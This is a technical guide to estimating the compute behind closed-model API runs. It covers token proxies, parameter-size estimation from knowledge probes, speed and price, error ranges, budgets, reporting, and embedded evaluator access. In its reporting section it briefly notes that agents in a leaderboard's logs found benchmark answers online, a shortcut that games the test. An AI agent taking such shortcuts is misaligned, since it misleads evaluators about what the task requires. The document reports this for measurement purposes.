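Standard list prices are the best basis for comparison because promotions and negotiated discounts may not be available to other customers. Anthropic's published rate card is suitable because it specifies that promotional prices are not list prices. The amount actually paid is worth reporting alongside the cost at list prices.

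For example, an entry for a GPT-6.2 Astra run might read "$51.00 at OpenAI's standard prices of 21 November 2026; $25.50 paid, using the batch service; 1 million fresh input tokens, 20 million cached, 1.5 million written to the cache for 30 minutes and 0.5 million output; no hosted tools". A reader can use the token counts to estimate compute and, if prices change, to recalculate the cost quickly.

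## From proxies to a compute range

An evaluator who knows how many tokens a model processed can estimate the FLOP by multiplying that number by 2N, where N is the number of active parameters. Closed providers rarely publish N, so the evaluator has to estimate it. The result should be a range because it includes errors from the token count, from N and from details of the service that the customer can't see.

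### Estimating size from what a model knows

A model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it can't work out the year in which an obscure museum opened. It has to store that fact in its weights, and a model with more weights can store more facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used this to estimate the size of closed models. The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, from the capital of Norway to the founding years of little-known colleges. After removing 89 ambiguous questions, Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models, which had between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

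accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

A tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 16 percentage points to the score. Solving for the number of parameters gives about 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5, which scored 82.6%. A score only 5 points higher would double the estimate.

Li tested the method by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the others. Half the predictions were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, and 72% were within a factor of 2. The 90% range is a factor of 3.2 in either direction, or 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Some predictions missed by more, including about 490 billion parameters for NVIDIA's Nemotron-70B, seven times its real size, and 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

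The main drawback for estimating compute is that the scores track total parameters, while the 2N rule needs active ones. The ratio of total to active parameters varies widely among open mixture-of-experts models. The *Inference Dashboard* from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware, lists Kimi K2.5 with 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters, a ratio of 31, and GLM-5 with 744 billion and 40 billion, a ratio of 19. For Qwen3-30B-A3B the ratio is about 10. If closed models fall in the same range, one with 1 trillion total parameters could have anywhere from 32 to 100 billion active.

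Models that decline to answer also look smaller than they are, because a refusal earns no points. Li's line gives about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and treats such estimates as lower bounds.

The estimates for closed models also depend heavily on the scoring rules. The first version of Li's paper, from April 2026, put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), a post on LessWrong, Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code and found that it raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't, and that 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. They present this figure as evidence that the method is unreliable, not as the model's true size.

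Li replied with estimates for GPT-5.5 that ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters under ten combinations of scoring rules and calibration models. Li conceded that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models" at present. The revised paper removes the penalty for wrong answers and reports ranges. It also shows that a penalty of two points per wrong answer would raise the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion and lower GPT-4.1's from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion, reversing their order. Both rules fit the open models about equally well, so the fit doesn't show which rule is right for the closed ones.

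### Estimating size from timing, speed and price

A larger model usually takes longer to run on the same chips, so response times give some indication of its size. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests of a method called NightVision on 32 open models. Its average error was 23% for the hidden dimension, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. For models above 3 billion parameters, the average error was about 53% for both the number of layers and the total parameter count.

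NightVision needs 100 billion to 1 trillion tokens per model, with a median of about 400 billion. At an illustrative price of $4 per million tokens, the median would cost $1.6 million. Ellis and colleagues tested it on models with up to 30 billion parameters, but not on closed services. They add that their timing estimates are untested in varied serving environments, which an evaluator of a commercial API would face.

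Output speed can give an upper bound on a model's size. At each decode step, the chips read the weights from memory, so the step takes at least as long as the weights' size divided by the memory bandwidth. *Token economics* (2026) uses total parameters in this formula because a large batch uses nearly all the experts. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) reports an output speed of 52.8 tokens per second for Claude Opus 5, or one token every 19 milliseconds. The upper bound this speed implies depends on the hardware.

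| Assumed hardware | Memory bandwidth | Most weights it could read in 19 ms | Parameters at 8 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with 8 NVIDIA B200 chips | 64 TB/s | 1.2 TB | 1.2 trillion |
| Rack with 72 chips (GB200 NVL72) | 576 TB/s | 10.9 TB | 10.9 trillion |

Storing the weights at 4 bits would double both ceilings, and speculative decoding that advances three tokens per step would triple them. Treating the ceiling as an estimate would greatly overstate the model's size, because other delays keep GPUs well below the speed their bandwidth allows. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calculates that the B200 server's bandwidth would let it generate 3,047 tokens per second with GLM-5 for a single user, but actual GPUs are far slower.

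Active parameters have a clearer effect on prefill than on decode. Epoch AI explains that having fewer active parameters speeds up inference only when arithmetic is the bottleneck, as it usually is in prefill. For a model with N active parameters, the time per input token is then roughly 2N divided by the chips' effective arithmetic speed. But the customer doesn't know that speed, and doubling the assumed speed doubles the estimate of N.

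An evaluator who guesses the provider's costs can narrow the range by combining speed with price. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) compares GPT-4o with GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens, and GPT-4 Turbo at no more than 55 tokens per second for $30. Using a model of serving costs on H200 chips at $3 an hour, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about an eighth of GPT-4's parameters, or roughly 200 billion in total. He warned that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 2.

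However, the same model can be sold at several speeds and prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* describes a fast mode for Claude Opus that was 2.5 times as fast for six times the price. The fast version would seem to be 40% of the standard version's size if we assumed that speed was inversely proportional to size, but six times its size if we assumed that price was proportional to size.

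MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) found that prices for the same model often varied tenfold across providers, although size was a good predictor of price within one provider. It also found that providers often priced mixture-of-experts models like dense models with a size between the active and total parameter counts, usually closer to the total. *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, by Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, found that input price tends to rise with size among models whose size is public. A line fitted to such data gives at best a rough estimate of a closed model's size, and that estimate reflects total parameters more than active ones.

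### Calibrating on open models

Evaluators can measure how well a proxy tracks compute by running their own tasks on an open model, where they control the hardware and know N.

1. Choose an open model with a published number of active parameters. Serve it with batch sizes, context lengths and caching like those of a commercial service.
2. Run the tasks with the same agent program as in the closed-model evaluation. Record what an API customer would see, and also the FLOP, accelerator-seconds and energy.
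3. Fit the relationship between the proxy and the compute. On a log scale, a straight line is often enough: log(compute) = a + b × log(proxy).
4. Use the fitted line, unchanged, to predict the compute of a second open model, preferably from another developer. Record how far off the predictions are.
5. Widen the range before applying the line to a closed model.

For FLOP, it's better to fit a correction factor for the 2N rule than to fit raw FLOP. If a run uses 1.4 times the FLOP that 2N × tokens predicts, for example because of long contexts, the correction factor is 1.4. A line fitted to raw FLOP would mix this factor with the first model's size and would fail on any model of a different size.

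The test in step 4 matters because a line can fit one family of models well and another poorly. Ellis and colleagues found that one line described the response times of most of their models but that the Qwen3.5 family needed a separate one. Testing only the other families would not have revealed this.

How much to widen the range in step 5 is partly a matter of judgement. With only one test model, the range should at least cover the error found on that model, in both directions. With several, the evaluator can calculate a range from the spread of the errors. Suppose the fitted line is tested on five open models, and their actual compute is 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.8 times the prediction. The standard deviation of the natural logarithms of these ratios is 0.425. The 95% range for a sixth model is then:

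exp(2.78 × 0.425 × √(1 + 1/5)) ≈ 3.6

The 2.78 comes from the t-distribution, which accounts for the small number of test models, and the square root accounts for uncertainty in the average. The range is a factor of 3.6 in each direction, although none of the five predictions was off by more than a factor of 1.8. Adding more models would narrow the range, while adding tasks on the same five models would hardly change it.

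Even this range assumes that the closed model resembles the open ones. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* makes this assumption when it uses Kimi K2.6 to estimate how many tokens the world's chips could serve, and notes that little is known about how closed frontier models' architectures might differ. The earlier energy estimates for Mistral's API had the same limitation.

Li's study shows a risk in the last step. It had 93 calibration models, but only two open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the Kimi K2.5/K2.6 line, had a trillion parameters or more. Any estimate above that size extrapolates the fitted line well past most of the data.

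### Combining the errors

Suppose a run of a closed model newly processed 1 million tokens and the evaluator's best estimate of N is 100 billion. The 2N rule gives 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The evaluator judges, with 95% confidence, that each part of the estimate is within the following factor of the truth:

- token count: 1.1
- active parameters: 3
- caching and serving: 2

These factors are illustrative. "Within a factor of 3" means between one third and three times the estimate. Logarithms suit such errors because they turn multiplication into addition, so an estimate that is three times too high and one that is three times too low are equally far off on a log scale.

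If the errors are independent, they will rarely all be large and in the same direction. The evaluator can then square the logarithms, add them and take the square root, as with standard deviations:

√((ln 1.1)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 2)²) = √(0.009 + 1.207 + 0.480) = 1.30

e^1.30 ≈ 3.7

The range is therefore 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP divided and multiplied by 3.7, or about 5 × 10¹⁶ to 7.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If all three errors go the same way, the factors multiply to 6.6 (1.1 × 3 × 2), and the range widens to about 3 × 10¹⁶ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

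The evaluator needs to justify treating the errors as independent. If they inferred N from the provider's speed by assuming a certain chip, and used the same assumption to estimate the effects of serving, then being wrong about the chip would make both estimates wrong. The errors might add up or partly cancel, depending on the calculation, so the factor of 3.7 would no longer have a clear basis. Reporting both 3.7 and 6.6 shows how much the result depends on assuming independence.

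A sensitivity test changes one assumption at a time and recalculates the result. The next table does this for the independent case.

| Change | Combined factor |
|---|---|
| None | 3.7 |
| Token count exact | 3.7 |
| Serving within 1.4 instead of 2 | 3.2 |
| Serving within 4 instead of 2 | 5.9 |
| Parameters within 1.7 instead of 3 | 2.4 |
| Parameters within 4.5 instead of 3 | 5.3 |

Even an exact token count would barely narrow the compute range, because the errors combine as a sum of squares and the error in N is the largest. An evaluator with extra time should use it to improve the estimate of N.

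Knowledge probes alone would support a factor close to the 4.5 in the last row. Li's factor of 3.2 covers 90% of cases, which corresponds to about 4.0 for 95% if the errors follow a normal distribution on the log scale. Allowing for a ratio of total to active parameters between 10 and 31 raises it to about 4.5. A factor of 3 therefore requires further evidence about the model, such as a credible report of its architecture.

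The serving factor of 2 can also be too small if the usage record doesn't list cached tokens, or if speculative decoding more than doubles the arithmetic per output token. An evaluator can exclude rejected draft tokens from the estimate, but should say so.

### Why ratios are safer

Many evaluations only need to know how much more compute one run used than another. If both runs use the same model, N appears in both estimates and cancels:

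(2N × tokens in run B) ÷ (2N × tokens in run A) = tokens in run B ÷ tokens in run A

An error in N makes both estimates too high or too low by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ratio. The token and serving errors remain, once for each run. If they are independent:

√(2 × (ln 1.1)² + 2 × (ln 2)²) = 0.99

e^0.99 ≈ 2.7

If the serving error is the same in both runs, it cancels too. Only the token errors are left:

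√(2 × (ln 1.1)²) = 0.135

e^0.135 ≈ 1.14

| What is compared | Errors that remain | 95% factor |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of different closed models | All, in both runs | 6.3 |
| Two runs of one model, unrelated serving errors | Tokens and serving | 2.7 |
| Two runs of one model, serving errors with a correlation of 0.5 | Tokens and part of serving | 2.0 |
| Two runs of one model, identical serving errors | Tokens | 1.14 |

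Suppose run A processed 1 million tokens and run B processed 2.5 million. Their absolute ranges, 0.5 to 7.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and 1.4 to 18 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, overlap substantially. This overlap doesn't show that the runs could have used equal compute, because the ranges are wide mainly due to uncertainty in N, which is the same for both runs. If the serving errors are also the same, run B used between 2.2 and 2.9 times as much compute as run A. If they are unrelated, the ratio is between 0.9 and 6.7, so equal compute is just possible.

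The serving errors are most likely to be similar when the runs use similar text and the same model version, service tier and cache setting, and happen at about the same time. Interleaving the runs also helps. Token errors can also cancel if the provider overstates every count by the same percentage.

N doesn't cancel completely if one run has much longer contexts. Attention adds work that the 2N term leaves out, and its share of the total depends on N. The 50-turn run with a perfect cache processed 108,500 new tokens, about 11 times as many as the 10,000-token example in the first section. With attention included and N at 100 billion, it used about 17 times as many FLOP. With the same attention dimensions, that ratio would be 28 if N were a third as large and 13 if N were three times as large. Comparing runs with similar context lengths avoids most of this problem.

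### What repeated runs can reduce

Some errors vary randomly from run to run. A model may reason for longer on one attempt than on another, or the provider may happen to have a warm cache. Averaging reduces the effect of these errors in proportion to the square root of the number of runs. It doesn't reduce a systematic error, such as an estimate of N that is twice the true value, because that error is the same in every run.

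Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the typical compute for a task. Individual runs vary within a factor of 2.5, N is uncertain by a factor of 3, and there are no other errors. With one run, the combined uncertainty is a factor of 4.2. With 16 runs, the random part shrinks from 2.5 to 1.26, because its logarithm is divided by 4, and the combined factor falls to 3.1. With 100 runs it falls to 3.0, and further runs can't bring it below 3 because they don't reduce the uncertainty in N.

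Repeating runs helps much more with ratios. To compare two effort settings on the same model, the evaluator can take the geometric mean of the runs at each setting and divide one by the other. The uncertainty in N cancels because both settings use the same model. With one run per setting, random variation makes the ratio uncertain by a factor of 3.7. With 16 runs per setting, that factor falls to 1.4.

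A tight cluster of results can therefore be misleading. Ellis and colleagues found that collecting more timing data barely improved their size estimates for models above 3 billion parameters. The measurements were already precise, and the remaining error came from the formula that converted them into a size. An evaluator who reported only the spread between repeated measurements would greatly understate the error.

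### Using bounds

Sometimes the evaluator can't justify a 95% factor but can set an upper or lower limit. For example, an old log of the 50-turn run might include the totals of 2.95 million input tokens and 25,000 output tokens, but not how many of the input tokens came from the cache. The number of newly processed tokens could then be anywhere from 108,500 to 2,975,000, which is the 27-fold caching gap from earlier.

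The midpoint on a log scale is about 570,000 tokens, which is within a factor of 5.2 of both limits. The midpoint is only a convenient summary, because the cache may have worked almost perfectly or not at all, so it's clearer to carry both limits through the calculation. With N between 33 and 300 billion, the 2N term gives 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP at the low end and 1.8 × 10¹⁸ at the high end, a 250-fold range. The cached-token count from a usage record would remove most of the uncertainty about tokens but leave the ninefold uncertainty about N.

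An evaluator can use even a wide bound to check whether a run stayed below a threshold. If the threshold is 10¹⁹ FLOP, an upper bound of 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP leaves room for attention and other extra work. But bounds depend on their assumptions. The speed ceiling for Claude Opus 5 rises ninefold if the provider uses a rack instead of a single server, so a report should state the assumed hardware next to the bound.

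### When agreement between proxies means little

The provider calculates the bill from the token count, so the bill adds almost no evidence about compute beyond the count itself. If a run has three times the tokens, takes three times as long and costs three times as much, an evaluator therefore has fewer than three independent pieces of evidence that it used three times the compute. If the token count is 20% too high, the output charge will be 20% too high as well, so comparing the two won't reveal the error.

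Elapsed time is better evidence because it can reveal an inflated token count. But longer output raises both the count and the time, and neither shows whether the provider changed N, the batch size or the number of rejected draft tokens. When the two agree, this supports the token count more than the compute estimate.

The effect on the range can be large. Suppose an evaluator averages three estimates, each within a factor of 3. If their errors are independent, the average is within a factor of 1.9. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it's within 2.8, hardly better than one estimate alone. The general formula for the error of an average of n estimates, on the log scale, is:

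error of one estimate × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors. Evaluators will rarely know its value, but they can ask whether a single mistake could make all the estimates wrong in the same direction. A wrong guess about the chips could do this to sizes inferred from price and from speed.

Estimates from different kinds of evidence are more useful together. For GPT-4o, Erdil inferred about 200 billion total parameters from speed and price. GPT-4o's score of 65.4% on Li's questions corresponds to about 390 billion, with a 90% range of 120 billion to 1.2 trillion. A wrong guess about OpenAI's profit margin would affect only the first estimate, and frequent refusals would affect only the second. Their overlap modestly supports a total of a few hundred billion, though neither method gives the number of active parameters.

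## Which comparisons hold and what to report

Errors that two runs share largely cancel in the ratio of their compute estimates. Runs that differ more in model, date and provider share fewer errors, so comparisons between them are less reliable.

| What differs | Proxy to use | Error that remains | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One setting, on the same day | Newly processed input and output tokens | Variation between runs, small counting errors | "High effort took 2.2 to 2.9 times as many FLOP as low effort" |
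| The date | The same tokens, plus a fixed set of test prompts | Unannounced changes to the model or the service | "The model sold under this name generated 30% fewer tokens in November than in June" |
| The model, from one provider | Billed tokens and cost at list prices | The ratio of active parameters | "Model B generated three times as many tokens and cost half as much" |
| The provider | Cost at list prices, or elapsed time | Model sizes, tokenizers, counting rules, chips and margins | "System A cost $5 per task and System B cost $2, at prices of 1 December" |
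| Closed against open | A FLOP range for the closed model, a calculated figure for the open one | The closed model's size and both models' serving conditions | "The closed model took at least five times as many FLOP" |

Even a comparison between two settings of the same model has to specify whether it is in FLOP or energy. Suppose low effort processes 100,000 new input tokens and generates 10,000, while high effort generates 40,000 from the same input. By the 2N rule, high effort takes 1.27 times as many FLOP. If an output token takes 35 times as much energy as an input token, as in the measurements used for the 50-turn run, high effort takes about 3.3 times as much energy. Listing input and output tokens separately lets readers calculate both ratios.

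**One model over time.** A provider can change a model without changing its name. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hosting company Together AI replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version on the day the newer version was released, and kept the same endpoint name. An evaluator can look for such changes by sending the same few dozen prompts in every session and comparing the accuracy and length of the answers. A clear shift suggests a different model or configuration, though stable results don't rule out a change.

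**Two models from one provider** usually have their tokens counted the same way, but their sizes are unknown. The evaluator can rank them by FLOP if the model with more active parameters also processed more tokens in contexts of similar length. Otherwise, the token ratio has to exceed the largest plausible ratio of active parameters. For example, if Model B processed 12 times as many tokens as Model A and has at least a quarter of its active parameters, Model B used at least three times as many FLOP.

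**Models from different providers.** The error factors from the previous section make the estimated compute ratio between two closed models uncertain by a factor of 6.3. An estimated twofold difference in FLOP therefore doesn't show which model used more. An estimated tenfold difference means a true ratio between 1.6 and 63, which supports the claim that one model used more compute, but not that it used ten times more. Cost and waiting time can be compared without converting them to FLOP, so they make better headline figures.

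Comparing the FLOP of a closed model with that of an open model is safer than comparing two closed models, because the evaluator can calculate the open model's figure. The uncertainty falls to a factor of 3.7. For example, if the closed run took between 0.5 × 10¹⁷ and 7.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the open run took 10¹⁶, the closed run took 5 to 74 times as many.

Comparing an open model on an evaluator's server with a closed model behind an API comes last because the comparison fails so easily for chip time, energy and money. Chip time per token varied 127-fold with batching in Verma's tests, so an open model on a server handling few requests could look far more wasteful than a closed model on a busy API. Prices are also hard to compare because the evaluator's rent covers idle hours and the API price includes a profit margin.

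### What "equal budget" means

Two evaluations can each give systems an equal budget, measured in different units, and rank them differently. Suppose System A generates 1,000 output tokens per turn, which takes 20 seconds and costs $0.04. System B generates 2,000 tokens per turn, which takes 10 seconds and costs $0.01. In 40 turns, A solves 60% of the tasks and B solves 55%. Each system's score rises by 10 percentage points whenever its number of turns doubles and falls by 10 whenever it halves. The example leaves out input tokens and tool time for simplicity.

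| Matched on | Budget per task | A's turns | B's turns | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60% | 55% |
| Output tokens | 40,000 | 40 | 20 | 60% | 45% |
| Time | 800 seconds | 40 | 80 | 60% | 65% |
| Money | $1.60 | 40 | 160 | 60% | 75% |

A wins under a turn or token budget, and B wins under a time or money budget. None of these budgets gives the two systems equal compute. At equal FLOP, B would win only if it had less than about 35% of A's active parameters, and an outside evaluator may not know that ratio.

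A money budget shows what a customer can get for a given price, and a time budget shows what a user can get before a deadline. A token budget is suited to comparing settings of one model. A turn budget is the hardest to interpret because turns vary so much.

Even a budget of "one million tokens" is ambiguous. If the budget counts all input, including re-sent history, the earlier 50-turn run would reach it during turn 28. If it counts only newly processed tokens and the cache works perfectly, the whole run uses only 108,500 tokens.

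The choice of budget matters less if the evaluator records score and usage throughout each run, because readers can then compare the systems at any budget up to the largest one tested.

### Runs stopped by a limit

When a limit stops a run, the compute used is only a lower bound on what the run would have needed to finish. Some of these runs might never have succeeded, even without the limit.

Suppose ten runs have a limit of 1 million tokens. Six solve the task, after 200,000, 250,000, 300,000, 350,000, 400,000 and 600,000 tokens. The other four reach the limit. The average for the successful runs is 350,000 tokens, which makes the task look too easy because it leaves out the four longest runs. Counting those four as 1 million each gives an average of 610,000. This is the average number of tokens used, and a lower bound on the average number needed to solve the task.

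The median is more useful here. It lies halfway between the fifth and sixth lowest token counts, at 500,000 tokens, however many tokens the four runs that reached the limit would have needed. This works as long as more than half the runs succeed before the limit. A good entry would read "6 of 10 runs solved the task, 4 reached the limit of 1 million tokens, median tokens needed 500,000".

Runs that fail for other reasons need their own categories. A wrong answer submitted after 50,000 tokens isn't evidence that the agent needed more compute. A run may also fail because of the infrastructure. Kapoor and colleagues found that if an agent hits a provider's rate limit and doesn't retry or report the error, the evaluation software marks the task as wrong. On three benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks.

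### How the Holistic Agent Leaderboard tracks cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), led by researchers at Princeton University, is a public comparison of AI agents that reports cost alongside accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, an average of $1.84 each. The models date from 2025 and are now old, but the method is still useful.

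HAL's software logs every model call and labels it with its task. It records the token counts and multiplies them by prices from a single list, dated 24 September 2025, which users can update. The published logs contain about 2.5 billion tokens.

For each benchmark, HAL plots accuracy against cost and draws a Pareto frontier, a line through the best accuracy available at each cost. The frontier also accounts for splitting tasks between agents. If one agent scores 20% for $10 and another scores 40% for $50, sending half the tasks to each would score about 30% for $30. A third agent that costs $30 is on the frontier only if it scores at least 30%.

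Higher spending often brought no benefit. The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on it in seven. The ranking also depended on the unit. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when the team measured tokens, but in only one when it measured dollars.

The agent program made a large difference too. HAL tested two of them on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites.

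| Model | Accuracy with SeeAct | Cost with SeeAct | Accuracy with Browser-Use | Cost with Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37% | $246 | 40% | $1,577 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 42% | $171 | 32% | $736 |

Kapoor and colleagues highlight a ninefold cost difference between GPT-5 with SeeAct and Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use, which were only two points apart in accuracy. These setups differ in both model and program. With the model fixed, Browser-Use cost 6.4 times as much as SeeAct for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.3 times as much for GPT-5.

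HAL's best-known finding is that more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The paper's abstract describes this as higher reasoning effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong because the 21 include ties. Most configurations were run only once because repeating them would have cost too much. If extra reasoning made no difference, about half the comparisons would come out this way by chance. For the Claude models, "high" reasoning effort meant a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens, a quarter of what UK AISI's Inspect uses for the same label. The result shows that a modest increase in reasoning didn't reliably help these agents, but larger increases might have had a different effect.

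The agent program SWE-Agent used caching, but HAL counted its cached tokens at full price, so its reported costs, such as $1,790 for Claude Opus 4.1 on 50 software problems, are too high. This weakens the finding that general-purpose agent programs cost less than specialised ones in 20 of 24 comparisons, since half of those comparisons involve SWE-Agent.

HAL doesn't compare elapsed times. It ran hundreds of tasks in parallel, which affected the timings, and running them one at a time would have taken weeks. The team plans to time a small sample separately.

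### How other evaluators report usage

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed six other agent leaderboards and evaluation frameworks. One compared costs across configurations, and another did so partly. Inspect was among the four that did not, but AISI has since used it to publish scores as a function of total tokens. AISI's approach better shows what a model could do with more compute, while HAL's is better for choosing an agent at a given price. Artificial Analysis's comparison of hosts also includes time per task and failed requests.

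Evaluators with special access can report things that ordinary customers can't. Before Claude Mythos 5.1 was released, METR (2026) tested it over 10 business days using API access with visible reasoning, so METR could count the reasoning tokens itself. But it based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. An outside reader would need the token use and limits behind each score to compare the scores at equal budgets.

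### What to report

Readers often can't work out how much compute a published run used, since most of the sources in AISI's survey gave no token limit. Reporting the following items would let readers check an estimate or redo it later.

| Item | What to record | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact ID, provider, any gateway and dates of the runs | Provider-reported |
| Agent program | Version, tools and rule for summarising context | Known to the evaluator |
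| Settings | Effort, output limit, service tier requested and tier used | Known, except the tier used, which is provider-reported |
| Usage | Every field for every request, under its original name | Provider-reported |
| Cache | Whether the evaluator allowed or prevented caching, and tokens read and written | Setting known, tokens provider-reported |
| Timestamps | Sending, first event, first text and completion | Measured |
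| Tool log | Each call and its duration, plus CPU time for local tools | Measured, except inside hosted tools |
| Limits | Every cap, and how many runs reached it | Known and measured |
| Failures | Every failed attempt and retry, with the reason | Measured |
| Prices | Price list, its date and any discount | Provider-reported |
| Compute | Range, assumed size and method | Inferred |

The original field names are worth keeping because providers define similar fields differently. The tool log helps explain surprisingly low usage. For example, HAL's logs for AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, show eight cases of agents finding the benchmark's answers online. Such a run counts as a success but is poor evidence of how much compute the task needs.

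The same estimate can mislead or inform, depending on how the evaluator words it.

- **Bad:** "The run used 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP."
- **Good:** "The run used an estimated 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (95% range 0.5 to 7.4 × 10¹⁷, if the errors are independent), inferred from 1 million newly processed tokens reported by the provider and an assumed 100 billion active parameters, uncertain by a factor of 3."

The good sentence is long, but a reader who later learns that the model has 50 billion active parameters can halve the estimate.

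### What providers could disclose

A provider could make these estimates much better without publishing its model's design. For example, it could define a normalised compute unit as the compute its smallest model needs for a million uncached input tokens in short prompts, then report each run's total in those units. Customers could compare compute use across all of that provider's models without knowing how many FLOP a unit represents. The figures would still reveal the models' relative sizes, so a competitor who learned the size of one could estimate the others.

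Comparing providers would require a common unit such as FLOP. An exact FLOP figure would reveal the model's size, because dividing it by the number of tokens gives about twice the number of active parameters. Rounding the figure would reveal less. If a provider said only that a model had between 50 and 200 billion active parameters, the midpoint on a log scale would be 100 billion, which is within a factor of 2 of the truth. In the previous section's example, this would reduce the combined uncertainty from a factor of 3.7 to 2.7.

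Some useful disclosures would reveal even less. Providers could publish a version number that changes whenever the weights or precision change, which would make comparisons over time more reliable. They could also state whether the usage record includes discarded parallel attempts.

Publishing aggregate compute figures has some precedent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company allocates its compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the measure. It covers resources for developing models, so it can't help a customer estimate the compute behind an API request.

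### Whether embedded evaluators can see compute records

Evaluators working inside a company could check compute figures that the public can't see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic cites compute information as an example of something too commercially sensitive to publish, and offers evaluators deep access instead.

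Under this kind of arrangement, METR staff reviewed internal data on training compute during an eleven-week assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This doesn't show that they could see the inference compute used by individual requests. Evaluators also may not be able to publish what they see. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR could disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted material.

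OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The assessors are METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of their access, which lists model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation. The list doesn't include compute records, but it only gives examples. The four areas in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) all concern whether models subvert human control.

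Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* has the most detailed terms. They cover raw reasoning, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents, but don't mention compute records. OpenAI will pay for the compute Transluce uses, but that doesn't disclose how much compute OpenAI's models use. With access to raw reasoning, Transluce could count the hidden tokens on some models and, if it can also see the usage records, compare the two. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during the pilot, and it will publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined.
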